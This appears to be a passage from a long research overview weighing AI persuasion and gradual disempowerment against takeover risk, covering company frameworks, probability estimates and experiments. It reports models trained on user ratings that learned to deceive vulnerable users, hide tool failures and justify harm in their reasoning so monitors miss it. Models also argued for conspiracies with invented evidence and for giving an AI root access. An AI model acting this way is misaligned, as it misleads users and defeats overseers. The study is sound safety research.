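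Much of this outside work also concerns today's harms. Researchers may learn how to run a good experiment from a study of false headlines on social media, but the study wasn't designed to find out whether a country could still govern itself after 20 years of relying on AI. A funder needs to count the people whose work would change if AI persuasion or dependence became more dangerous. Including every misinformation scholar would make the problem look crowded, but almost nobody would be left if the count were limited to people who call themselves alignment researchers.

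### What companies have undertaken to do

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which name the abilities they consider most dangerous and the precautions they will take when a model has those abilities. The companies revise these documents often, so a version from 2024 or 2025 may have been replaced.

| Document | Treatment of persuasion | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Dropped from the tracked abilities | Nothing under the framework. OpenAI relies on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political use and investigations of misuse |
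| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | A threshold for harmful manipulation | Test models for early signs. If a model reaches the threshold, show that the risk is acceptably low before releasing it |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 | Acknowledged as a possible risk, with no threshold | Nothing specific under the policy. Separate usage rules forbid customers to run influence operations |
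| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that companies must always assess | Assess the risk for the most capable models, reduce it to an acceptable level and report to the EU's AI Office |

#### OpenAI's change of course

OpenAI's first framework, a draft from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. A model counted as "high" risk if it could produce content more persuasive than typical human writing. OpenAI promised not to release a model that was still "high" after safeguards.

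The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. To be tracked, an ability has to create a risk of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The risk must also be plausible, measurable and new, and the harm must be either too sudden to respond to or impossible to undo. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through measures such as the investigations behind its reports on influence operations.

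The change is defensible, because a company can remove a propagandist's account and a gradual shift in opinion leaves more time to respond than the release of a virus does. But the new tests also exclude slow harms almost regardless of size. A decline in public judgement would be hard to measure and would never be sudden, and by the time anyone could show it was irreversible, it would be too late for a safeguard.

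The timing is also awkward, because a model as persuasive as the AI in the 2026 experiments would probably have counted as "high" under the 2023 definition, and OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk before releasing it.

#### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction five months later. Its threshold applies to a model that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. The definition includes no number, so it is hard to say how close current models are, though persuading a stranger to donate part of a £1 bonus is clearly not enough. The section on training and testing models covers how to test for this, along with the companies' other tests for manipulation.

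Anthropic explained in a footnote to its 2024 policy that researchers didn't yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough for the company to make commitments about it. Better measurements could remove that objection, but OpenAI's criteria would still exclude a persuasive model whose effects were gradual and reversible.

#### The EU code

Companies can use the code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. So in Europe, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to assess a risk for which their own frameworks set no threshold.

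The code describes manipulation fairly broadly, as AI helping someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, especially over long conversations in which people can't easily detect the influence. That would include an assistant that secretly favoured its owner's politics, but not an honest assistant whose users forgot how to manage without it. Signatories must also look for other risks to society as a whole, so a company could choose to assess dependence, but the code doesn't mention it.

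#### Limits of what one company can promise

Companies base their frameworks on what they can test and control as well as what they fear. Google DeepMind can run an experiment to check whether its model manipulates people, but it can't check whether a country's hospitals still employ doctors who could work without AI, and it couldn't fix the shortage if they didn't. So although all four documents leave out dependence, that is only weak evidence that dependence is unimportant.

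The Delphi researchers reached a similar view of structural risks. They concluded that safeguards inside a model can't solve these risks, and looked to competition policy, labour protection and other institutions instead. Their experts still assigned most of the responsibility for nearly every risk to AI developers and governments, and much less to users and the public.

### Neglected or unpromising?

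A field may be small because others have overlooked a good opportunity or because they looked at it and found nothing useful to do, so counting its researchers isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Work on how AI affects people's beliefs may get little attention for historical reasons that don't imply it would fail. Christiano stayed with intent alignment because he was good at it, and people who learned from him had reason to do the same. Funders who know takeover research well can judge a proposal on scheming more easily than one on the health of public debate.

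The 2025 survey provides weak evidence, from only four or five raters, about how promising the work is. The raters gave human-AI interaction 3.5 for tractability, well above the 2.75 for preventing models from copying themselves. Human-AI interaction ranked low mainly because they thought it less important. A reader who accepts the case for gradual disempowerment would dispute that judgement, but could still accept the raters' view that funding would produce progress.

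The difficulty also varies within the subject. A few teams measured AI persuasion fairly well within about two years, so that work was tractable, though each new experiment may add less as more people take it up. Comparing whole communities would require years of data and the cooperation of many institutions. This is partly why nobody has done it well yet, and why an extra million dollars might achieve little.

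A funder could learn more by publishing a call for proposals on dependence and collective epistemics. If it drew many strong applications that nobody else would fund, that would suggest the field lacks money. If it drew few strong applications, the field would be short of people or ideas, and a larger budget alone wouldn't help.

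## Estimating how high the problems should rank

In 2021, Shah and Dai tried to quantify their disagreement in the comments under a LessWrong post about human values. Dai had asked what an aligned assistant should do with a moral argument from its user's friend if a hostile AI might have manipulated the friend. Shah thought such problems deserved attention but mattered less than intent alignment, and Dai asked for rough figures.

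Shah called the resulting numbers "very fake" and said that a result in favour of persuasion would have led Shah to distrust the numbers rather than change priorities. They are still a useful starting point because Shah precisely defined what they measured.

### What a problem's weight means

By Shah's definition, the weight of AI persuasion is the probability that both of these are true:

1. An existential catastrophe happens.
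2. It would not have happened if people had solved AI persuasion and the world had otherwise been exactly the same.

Suppose persuasive AI helps to cause a catastrophe in 5 of 100 possible futures, but in 4 of those a war would have destroyed civilisation anyway. Work on persuasion alone could then prevent catastrophe in at most 1 of the 100 futures, so the weight of persuasion is 1%, not 5%.

Dai supposed that intent alignment had a weight of 10%, and Shah agreed that persuasion's weight would then be about 0.1%. The 10% fits an earlier interview, *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, in which Shah gave a 90% chance that AI would be safe without additional intervention. Dai found the hundredfold gap extreme and thought alignment mattered one to five times as much as persuasion.

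### Five estimates of different things

| Source | What the estimate compares | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shah, 2021 | Failure of intent alignment against AI persuasion, by the definition above | 10% against 0.1%, or 100 to 1 |
| Dai, 2021 | The same | Between 1 to 1 and 5 to 1 |
| Barnes, 2021 | Standard alignment failures against persuasion as a separate problem | Perhaps 10 to 1 |
| Davidson, 2025 | Extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, against all humans losing control despite solved alignment | About 10 to 1 |
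| A LessWrong commenter, 2025 | Direct takeover against gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and loss of democracy | About 10% against 40%, or 1 to 4 |

Only Shah and Dai were answering the same question. Davidson and the commenter put concentration of power on opposite sides of the comparison, which could explain much of their apparent disagreement by a factor of 40. Someone who gave 36% to extreme concentration of power, 4% to the disempowerment of everyone and 10% to takeover would match the commenter's figures exactly. They would also come close to Davidson's if Davidson meant concentration of power and takeover combined.

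The commenter also lowered the takeover figure from 20% to 10% to allow for safeguards, but did not mention doing the same for the 40%. A country that loses its democracy may get it back, so part of the 40% may not be existential.

The three estimates from 2021 predate ChatGPT. Later results give reasons both to raise and to lower the weight of persuasion. AI has out-persuaded champion debaters in typed conversation, but a chatbot that argued covertly with its users for eight weeks barely changed their views. Neither result provides much evidence about whether changed beliefs could lead to something irreversible.

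### Shah's reasons for the hundredfold gap

#### A chain of conditions

Shah considered the case for AI persuasion speculative because several things have to go wrong together. People must choose to use AI to be very persuasive rather than retire in luxury to small communities of their own. AI must be better at persuading than at defending people against persuasion, or people must choose not to defend themselves. The result must be bad enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

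Shah didn't give each condition its own probability, but 50%, 20% and 1% would multiply to 0.1%. The 50% now looks too low, since campaigns and foreign propagandists have already tried to persuade people with AI, but raising it to 100% would only double the result. Raising the 1% to 10% would multiply the result by ten, and no experiment has come close to measuring that probability.

Shah and Dai argued mostly about the second condition. Shah expected an assistant to notice that a letter was one-sided and tell its user that a different letter could have convinced them of the opposite. Dai replied that people fall for bad counterarguments too, so hearing them may do more harm than good. Dai added that friends might stop sending their ideas for fear that the recipient's AI would argue them into the opposite view. Shah agreed that a user would be in trouble if their AI couldn't find the counterarguments,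 but saw no reason to expect that.

Splitting a claim into steps can also make almost anything look unlikely. If ten steps are independent and each has an 80% chance, their joint probability is only 11%. But steps are rarely independent. Defences, for example, are more likely to fall behind if rich movements spend heavily on persuasive AI. The discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* covers both this danger, known as the multiple-stage fallacy, and the opposite one, that leaving a claim whole can hide how many conditions it depends on.

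A fair comparison would treat takeover the same way, since it also needs several things to go wrong. Shah accepted that the case for alignment failure was "still quite conjunctive", though less speculative. Shah's three conditions also cover only one route to catastrophe, roughly the one in which some group uses AI to entrench itself, and leave out the route in which worse collective epistemics stop a society from dealing with a different danger.

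#### Many rival risks

Shah guessed that talking to many other people about their worries would turn up between 10 and 300 more risks about as serious and plausible as persuasion. Shah also assumed that each catastrophe would count towards only one risk, so the weights of all the risks could add up to no more than 100%. If the risks were equal, each could have a weight of at most 1 in 10 if there were ten of them, or 1 in 300 if there were 300.

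But the weights can overlap. If a misaligned AI could take over only by persuading a technician to disable its safeguards, solving either alignment or persuasion would prevent the catastrophe, so this scenario counts in full towards the weight of both problems.

The difference is greatest for collective epistemics. Suppose civilisation faces ten dangers, each with a 1% chance of destroying it. Only one can happen, and a society that reasoned well would have averted any of them. Each danger then has a weight of 1% and poor reasoning has a weight of 10%, so the weights add up to 20%, although the chance of catastrophe is only 10%. Shah's upper limit therefore fails for a problem that makes many others worse. But "solving" such a problem means making a whole society reason well, which may be harder than dealing with several of the ten dangers directly.

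In *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) expects AI to have many profound effects at once, so that variants of many feared outcomes arrive together. This is another reason not to divide a fixed total among competing risks. It doesn't clearly raise the rank of persuasion, because solving one of several simultaneous problems may not save anybody.

#### Catastrophes that would happen anyway

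That possibility was Shah's third reason. If AI persuasion contributed to a catastrophe, Shah would conclude that society had been very bad at coordinating. Such a society would probably have failed at other things too, so solving persuasion wouldn't have saved it. Shah saw alignment as more of a direct technical challenge, where a solution could work even in a badly coordinated world.

This reason could account for much of the gap. Suppose misaligned AI causes a catastrophe in 12% of futures and persuasion does in 1%, a ratio of 12 to 1. If something else would have caused the catastrophe anyway in a sixth of the misalignment cases and nine-tenths of the persuasion cases, the weights become 10% and 0.1%, a ratio of 100 to 1.

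In this argument, the persuasion problem is a symptom of bad coordination, but it could also be a cause. If AI propaganda is the reason two countries can't agree on a treaty, solving the persuasion problem would make the treaty more likely, and other problems more likely to be solved as a result. This benefit counts under Shah's definition only if the imagined world starts to differ from the real one early enough. Solving persuasion ten years before the catastrophe would give society ten years to coordinate better, while solving it the day before would change almost nothing else.

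Alignment may also depend on coordination more than Shah assumed. In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a co-author of the disempowerment paper predicted extreme trade-offs between safety and performance. Developers could then have a working solution to alignment and not use it, because competitors without it would win. In that case, the weight given to alignment should be discounted in the same way.

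The first and third reasons justify ranking persuasion well below alignment. A ratio of 100 to 1 is defensible if the estimate covers only people using persuasive AI to entrench their power. If it also includes damage to collective epistemics, a ratio closer to Barnes's 10 to 1 seems easier to defend, but nobody has the evidence to determine the exact number.

### From a problem's weight to one more researcher

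The weight of a problem is the value of solving all of it, whereas a funder usually has to decide where one more person should go. With diminishing returns, a rough rule is:

> value of one more person ≈ weight × tractability ÷ number of people already working on the problem

Tractability here means the share of the problem that would be solved if the number of people working on it doubled. The rule assumes that going from 10 people to 20 solves the same share as going from 200 to 400. If so, one extra person solves 20 times as much in the smaller field.

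Suppose 400 people work on takeover and 20 on persuasion and dependence, a ratio of 20 to 1. Both numbers are within the rough ranges from the staffing estimates. If takeover has 100 times the weight and the problems are equally tractable, an extra person is worth 100 ÷ 20 = 5 times as much on takeover. If takeover has only 10 times the weight, the extra person is worth 10 ÷ 20 = ½ as much there, or twice as much on persuasion and dependence.

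The table shows which problem one more person should work on, and by what margin, if tractability differs too.

| Weight of takeover relative to persuasion | Takeover work 5 times as tractable | Equally tractable | Persuasion work 5 times as tractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 (Shah) | Takeover, 25 to 1 | Takeover, 5 to 1 | Even |
| 10 to 1 (Barnes) | Takeover, 2.5 to 1 | Persuasion, 2 to 1 | Persuasion, 10 to 1 |
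| 3 to 1 (the middle of Dai's range) | Persuasion, 1.3 to 1 | Persuasion, 7 to 1 | Persuasion, 33 to 1 |

At either extreme, the weight almost determines which problem should rank higher. Under Shah's ratio, takeover work should come first unless persuasion work is more than five times as tractable, while under Dai's, persuasion work should come first unless takeover work is nearly seven times as tractable.

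In the middle row, the ranking depends on the other inputs. The staffing ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 1 to 25 to 1. With Barnes's weights and equal tractability, takeover ranks higher by 3.3 to 1 at the low end of that range, and persuasion ranks higher by 2.5 to 1 at the high end. A reader who finds Barnes's figure about right would therefore learn more from a better count of researchers, or from examining particular projects, than from arguing further about probabilities.

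#### How tractable the work is

The little evidence on tractability mostly favours takeover work. Duvenaud describes gradual disempowerment as "much less shovel-ready as a discipline", and thinks that work on AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on its overseers still needs more money. A researcher who commented on Kulveit's essay *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025) had many ideas for technical alignment but didn't know what to do about disempowerment. The commenter noticed that this created an impulse to dismiss the problem.

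Shah's own estimate included two such factors. Shah thought a piece of alignment work in 2021 was ten times as likely to address the right problem, because so little was known about what future AI would be able to do and when, but also ten times as hard to produce. The two factors cancel, so Shah's ratio for the value of extra work was also about 100.

Dividing that final 100 by 20 for staffing would probably count crowding twice, since alignment work is harder to produce partly because other people have already done the easier parts. Replacing Shah's second factor with the staffing ratio gives 100 × 10 ÷ 20 = 50 in favour of alignment. But the first factor should have shrunk since 2021, because researchers can now study persuasive AI directly.

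The rule is also unreliable for very small fields. It implies that the first person to work on a problem is enormously valuable, but a lone researcher may achieve little without colleagues, methods or agreed questions. Kulveit guessed in early 2025 that fewer than ten economists were taking gradual disempowerment seriously. The next few could contribute more than the existing ones, or they could spend years working out what to study.

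#### How many people would move

A result that favours persuasion by 2 to 1 justifies moving some people, but not most of the field, because the advantage shrinks as people move and disappears when the staffing ratio equals the ratio of weights (assuming equal tractability). In the example, 20 of the 420 people currently work on persuasion and dependence. The best division would put about 4 there at Shah's ratio, 38 at Barnes's and 105 at 3 to 1.

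So a funder who agrees with Barnes would want about 18 more people, and one who agrees with Shah would want 16 fewer. Any additional people needn't come from takeover research. Duvenaud points out that the two problems may need somewhat different skills. If so, hiring an economist or a psychologist would take almost nothing away from takeover research. The commenter with many ideas for technical alignment planned to keep working on it because the work was going well, but thought others in the field should consider working on disempowerment.

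### Whether the work can wait

Even a serious problem may not need many people working on it yet. Davidson argues that takeovers and coups are urgent because they may become obvious only when it is too late, and because powerful AI systems or people will resist any attempt to stop them. Gradual disempowerment, in Davidson's view, would be visible as it developed, and people could respond to it more effectively then, with powerful AI to help them, than they could today. Davidson agrees that the problem will deserve attention while it is happening but doubts that it deserves attention before then.

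Suppose the same amount of work would achieve three times as much in five years, thanks to better evidence and AI assistance. Waiting is then better if the work has more than a one-in-three chance of still being useful. If that chance falls to 20%, working now achieves more.

The replies to Davidson mostly give reasons to expect the chance to fall. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026) asks whether a society whose reasoning has already deteriorated could still recognise misalignment and coordinate a response. Most slow problems don't impair people's ability to detect them, but a society that has become worse at noticing its mistakes may not notice this decline.

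Kulveit often hears from alignment researchers that future aligned AI will solve the problem, and that if it doesn't, humanity is doomed anyway. He replies that before such AI exists, weaker AI will spread through the institutions that build it and make them less dependent on humans, which will affect whom the stronger AI serves. He accepts that this matters mainly if AI doesn't quickly seize control first.

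People may also knowingly choose short-term gains. One of the disempowerment paper's authors imagines someone accepting a deal that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes over everything they own. Others would have to accept similar deals to keep up, even if they cared about what came later.

Duvenaud says the crux is whether problems of collective action get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. Whether AI will help as much as Davidson hopes may depend on the answer. Duvenaud imagines neighbouring states in an arms race, each with a highly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. They might instead rush to commit first, forcing the other side to give way, while states with weaker diplomats refuse any complicated agreement for fear of losing power under it. If Duvenaud's pessimistic version is right, there is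 much less to gain from waiting for smarter AI.

Some of the work is also useful only if it is done early. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting now on AI tools for reasoning, negotiation and decision advice, so that people are already using them widely when AI begins to improve very rapidly. Finnveden's *What's important in "AI for epistemics"?* (2024) prioritizes subjects such as long-range strategy, where people find out late or never whether an answer was right. In those subjects, waiting brings better evidence very slowly.

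Davidson's argument also depends on someone monitoring for a decline. To see one as it happens, researchers need a baseline, and nobody can go back to test how well a hospital's doctors diagnosed patients before they had AI. The case for waiting is therefore strong for large programmes to redesign institutions around AI that doesn't exist yet, but weak for measuring people's skills and sources of information, which costs little and gets harder every year.

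### Errors that can reverse a ranking

Barnes's 10 to 1 ratio compares alignment failure with persuasion as a separate problem, but Barnes added that perhaps a quarter of catastrophes resembling alignment failure would involve large-scale persuasion. If alignment failure has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, persuasion as a separate problem has a 1% chance. Counting that quarter under both problems adds 2.5 percentage points to persuasion, bringing its total to 3.5% and lowering the ratio to about 3 to 1.

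Most of that increase may not count under Shah's definition, which attributes a takeover to persuasion only if the AI would have failed without it. If the AI could have used hacking instead in four out of five takeovers that involved persuasion, only half a percentage point of the increase remains. That brings persuasion to 1.5% and the ratio to about 7 to 1. The remaining half point belongs to both problems, so a funder who solved both could count it only once.

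An estimate is misleading if its inputs describe different problems. For example, an analyst might take the weight from the whole of society's ability to reason, the tractability from experiments with chatbots, and the number of researchers from the few who work on AI persuasion within AI safety. Each figure could be reasonable, but multiplying them together would make persuasion research look far better than it is. The opposite mistake is to use the narrower weight of AI persuasion and then divide by the number of all scholars who study propaganda and misinformation.

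**Setting a higher bar for one problem.** Davidson's review originally dismissed gradual disempowerment partly because it seemed less plausible than takeover or a coup. One of the disempowerment paper's authors objected that a risk only has to be plausible enough to be worth considering, and Davidson qualified the claim. A problem can come second and still deserve some of the researchers. If it had a tenth of takeover's weight and were equally tractable, it would deserve about one in eleven of the researchers divided between the two.

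## Training and testing models so that they inform rather than manipulate

A funder can support work that reduces the risks of both takeover and persuasion without first settling how much each matters relative to the other. The best candidate is training models to inform people rather than manipulate them, and testing whether the training succeeded. This would serve researchers focused on takeover, who want AI that reports honestly to its overseers, as well as those focused on disempowerment, who want AI that is honest with everyone else.

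### Why convincing is easier to reward than explaining

Companies train models partly by asking people to rate answers and adjusting the model to produce more of what they rate highly. Suppose a patient asks whether a new tablet is safe to take with grapefruit juice. One answer is a fluent and confident yes. Another says that the combination is probably dangerous, explains why, and admits some doubt. A rater with no medical training can immediately tell which answer is more convincing, but would need a pharmacist to know which is right. If raters prefer the confident answer often enough, the model will learn to sound confident.

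In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes called this gap a special case of the alignment problem, because developers end up rewarding something other than what they want. The same could happen when a model reports on its own safety. If overseers reward reports that look right to them, they may get reports that look right whether or not the model is safe.

Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats between a model and people earning $20 an hour. If, for illustration, an expert costs $200 an hour and needs an hour to check one answer, the same money buys 500,000 checks, or one for every 60 chats. A reader of the essay thought the gap was widest in philosophy, where people can say whether an argument convinced them but have little idea what would make it correct. The chats, though cheaper, are therefore least reliable on the moral arguments that worried Dai.

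Human ratings can also make models more truthful. *Artificial Influence* (2023) notes that GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from about 29% to 59% after training on human feedback. But a careful rater can look up most common misconceptions. Training on ratings is riskier when raters can't check the answers. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this risk in a 2024 experiment with real people, in which training on raters' approval led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions.

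Barnes advised companies not to train on unfiltered customer feedback, and to start by guaranteeing truthfulness in narrow subjects where they can measure it. Barnes also wanted the safety community to write a good guide for raters on how to judge truth. Other companies might adopt it to save themselves the work, as one had copied OpenAI's terms of use.

None of this fully solves the problem, because a wrong answer can be persuasive enough to convince even experts. Developers can check for this by including questions whose answers they know. If approval keeps rising while accuracy on those questions doesn't, the model is learning to convince. This check doesn't work for questions nobody can answer yet, including many of the most important ones. Researchers focused on AI takeover already work on this problem because they need ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors.

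### What a model can learn from a thumbs-up

Ratings from ordinary users are even more tempting to train on than ratings from paid staff, because they cost nothing and reflect what customers like. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the risks of doing so. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other models played the users and rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, let it talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process.

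| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Hearing nothing about the failure | To say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience soon after trying it | To leave out the risks |
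| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In these first runs, every user rewarded it, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy runs with mostly independent users who gave sensible feedback and only 2% who were easy to influence. The model learned to encourage harmful wishes in that 2% and to give everyone else proper advice. It used background information in each conversation to distinguish the two groups, and the result held even when that information didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

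Standard tests largely missed the change. The trained models scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxic language, with no difference when only 2% of users were vulnerable. A general test uses the same questions for every model, so it may not include the cues that set off the behaviour.

Two remedies also worked less well than Williams and colleagues expected:

- *Adding safety examples.* Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But they improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.
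- *Filtering the training data.* A second model removed conversations that looked harmful. This helped in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

The failure is easiest to see in conversations with the kinds of users the model was trained on, and usually only the developer has access to those conversations. AI judges caught the open encouragement of drug use but often missed subtler steering of users.

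This work is useful to researchers focused on AI takeover even if they don't care about persuasion. It produces a model that behaves well with nearly everyone but badly when it recognises certain cues, though no one intended this. When Williams and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Someone monitoring a model's reasoning for bad intent could read such a justification and find nothing alarming.

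The experiment's main weakness is that no real person took part. The researchers admit that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. The models were small, although Gemma-2 models learned similar behaviour, including one with 27 billion parameters, over three times as many.

There is more recent evidence for parts of this mechanism. Sharma and colleagues found that real users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could disempower them, so user feedback can favor such conversations outside simulations too. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes that in the persuasion experiments, rewarding persuasiveness in training also made models less accurate. Together, these results make it unwise to assume that user ratings are safe to train on, though neither shows that a company has trained a manipulative product by accident.

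### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

If accurate arguments were more convincing than false ones, rewarding a model for convincing people would do less damage. Costello and colleagues tested whether accurate arguments have this advantage in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75 out of 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated it again.

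| Model and instructions | Participants | Rise in belief when AI argued for the theory | Fall in belief when AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, free to invent evidence | 1,092 | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, free to invent evidence | 814 | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

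In the first two experiments, the model was about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at refuting one. The safeguards on ordinary GPT-4o made almost no difference. When the researchers told it to argue for the theory, it did so in 97% of conversations.

In the first experiment, participants who heard the AI argue for the conspiracy rated its arguments as stronger than did those who heard it argue against (4.1 out of 5, against 3.8). They also said they learned more that was new to them (6.2 out of 10, against 5.1). Both groups rated the AI as about equally unbiased. A company that trained a model on these ratings would have rewarded the version that misled people. One likely reason for the higher ratings is that participants already half believed the theory, so only the version arguing against it contradicted them.

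Truth did have some advantages. Arguments against a theory were more likely to change someone's mind completely. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard them moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour. The damage was also reversible. When a second AI corrected the false claims after the first experiment, belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. But that AI could see the whole conversation and corrected the claims immediately, which wouldn't normally happen outside a laboratory.

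The largest advantage was in what people were willing to repeat. In the fourth experiment, 1,272 participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. When AI argued against the theory, the share who would publicly support it fell by 24 percentage points. When AI argued for it, the three models that mostly followed this instruction raised the share by only 4 to 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, which would slow the spread of a falsehood, although nobody in the experiment published a post.

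#### What changed when the model had to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers removed GPT-4o's permission to invent evidence and told it to always argue truthfully. The share of clearly false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 23% to 6%, and their effect on belief fell by about three-fifths. The instruction had no detectable effect on its ability to argue against a conspiracy theory.

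The improvement had two sources. In about 15% of conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed. It often began by laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and these conversations lowered belief by 14 points. In the other 85%, accuracy made the model less persuasive, but it still raised belief in the false theory by an average of about 8 points, an estimate worked out from the overall result.

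The fourth experiment compared newer models, all with their ordinary safeguards and all with permission to invent evidence:

| Model | How often it argued for the theory when told to | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

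GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, which shows that a developer can build this kind of resistance into a leading model. The results for the other three models show that the resistance doesn't come automatically with greater ability. Claude was the most persuasive of those three even though it made the fewest false claims, which fits the earlier evidence that lying more doesn't make a model more convincing.

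#### True facts in the service of a false conclusion

Requiring a model to be accurate doesn't stop it from misleading people through its choice of facts. Suppose a model is trying to convince someone that a safe vaccine is dangerous. It can describe five people who fell ill after the injection, quote the manufacturer's list of side effects and mention an old scandal at the same company. All of this may be true, but the model leaves out that millions of people had the injection and that the illness is just as common among those who didn't.

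Costello and colleagues found that even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the model that had to be truthful raised belief in conspiracies by 5 points. Fact-checkers will struggle with arguments that mislead through accurate claims, because they check one claim at a time. Every summary leaves some facts out, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives the selective use of facts as an example of why there may be no clear boundary between rational persuasion and manipulation.

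A better test would measure what readers believe afterwards. One group could read an AI's summary of a subject and another group an expert's, and both could then answer questions about the whole subject. If the AI's readers answer less accurately, the AI has misled them, even if every sentence it wrote was true. A second AI could also list the omitted facts that would most change a reader's mind, but this fails if both models overlook the same facts.

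Another weakness of an accuracy rule is that whoever writes a model's instructions can delete it, so it offers no protection against the model's owner unless training has made it hard to remove. The rule also depends on the model's idea of what is true, and Barnes warned that even careful attempts to make AI truthful could lock in existing biases and assumptions.

A sentence in the instructions doesn't help researchers who focus on AI takeover much, because a model with its own aims could ignore it. The findings on selective facts are more useful to them, because an AI trying to get its overseers to release it could report only the safety tests it had passed, and a monitor that looked for false statements would find none.

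### Testing whether a model will try

Most persuasion experiments measure how well a model persuades people when told to. Whether the model will try to persuade them is a separate question. A very persuasive model that refuses to recruit for a terrorist group is safer, in that respect, than a mediocre one that agrees.

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which tests whether models will try to persuade people. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, built the test. It instructs one model to persuade another, which plays a person who disagrees. After each message, a third model judges whether the first model tried to change the person's mind, regardless of whether it succeeded. The test has 600 topics in six groups, from harmless opinions about cake to incitement to murder.

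Since no human receives the messages, researchers can test topics that would be unethical to test on people. Counting attempts also avoids a false sense of security, because a message that fails with one person may work on someone more vulnerable, and sending a million more costs very little.

Models' results on persuasion tests have changed quickly. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025) reported that even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried to persuade in about 30% of cases on the most harmful topics. GPT-4o refused 10% to 40% of the time, but almost never refused after the researchers retrained it to remove its safeguards. The researchers told Google about their results, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to attempt harmful persuasion.

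That improvement didn't last. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade in response to almost every request on harmful topics, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same topics. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed below 10%. So developers know how to prevent such attempts, but they have to test each new model, because it can be more willing to make them than its predecessor.

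#### The requests that matter most for this debate

The low scores for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 are for topics such as torture and human trafficking. The two models refused only 15% to 20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on statements that would weaken human control over AI. One of the statements about human control is that the user should grant the AI root access, or full control of a computer system. Researchers focused on AI takeover have most reason to want this part of the test, because a misaligned AI might need to persuade someone to give it that access.

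Even so, the test measures obedience. A model that agrees to argue for root access is following an instruction, whereas an AI attempting a takeover would argue for it without being told to. A model could therefore refuse every request in the test and still manipulate people for its own purposes, while a model with no purposes of its own could fail because it obeys.

Small changes to the test setup can also change the scores. Removing two sentences from the instructions, one of which told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, lowered Gemini 3 Pro's rate on harmful topics to 75%. Its rate was about 25% on a setting that made it reason for longer, compared with about 90% on the low setting. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero on both settings. Language may matter too. Begmuratov, in *Reproducing FAR.AI’s study on LLMs*, found that four open models tried to promote conspiracy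 theories 85% to 100% of the time, and that the safeguards of small models were weaker in Uzbek. A developer can check for this by rewording and translating the test, and if the score changes a lot, a good score on one version means little.

#### Willingness and success in the same experiment

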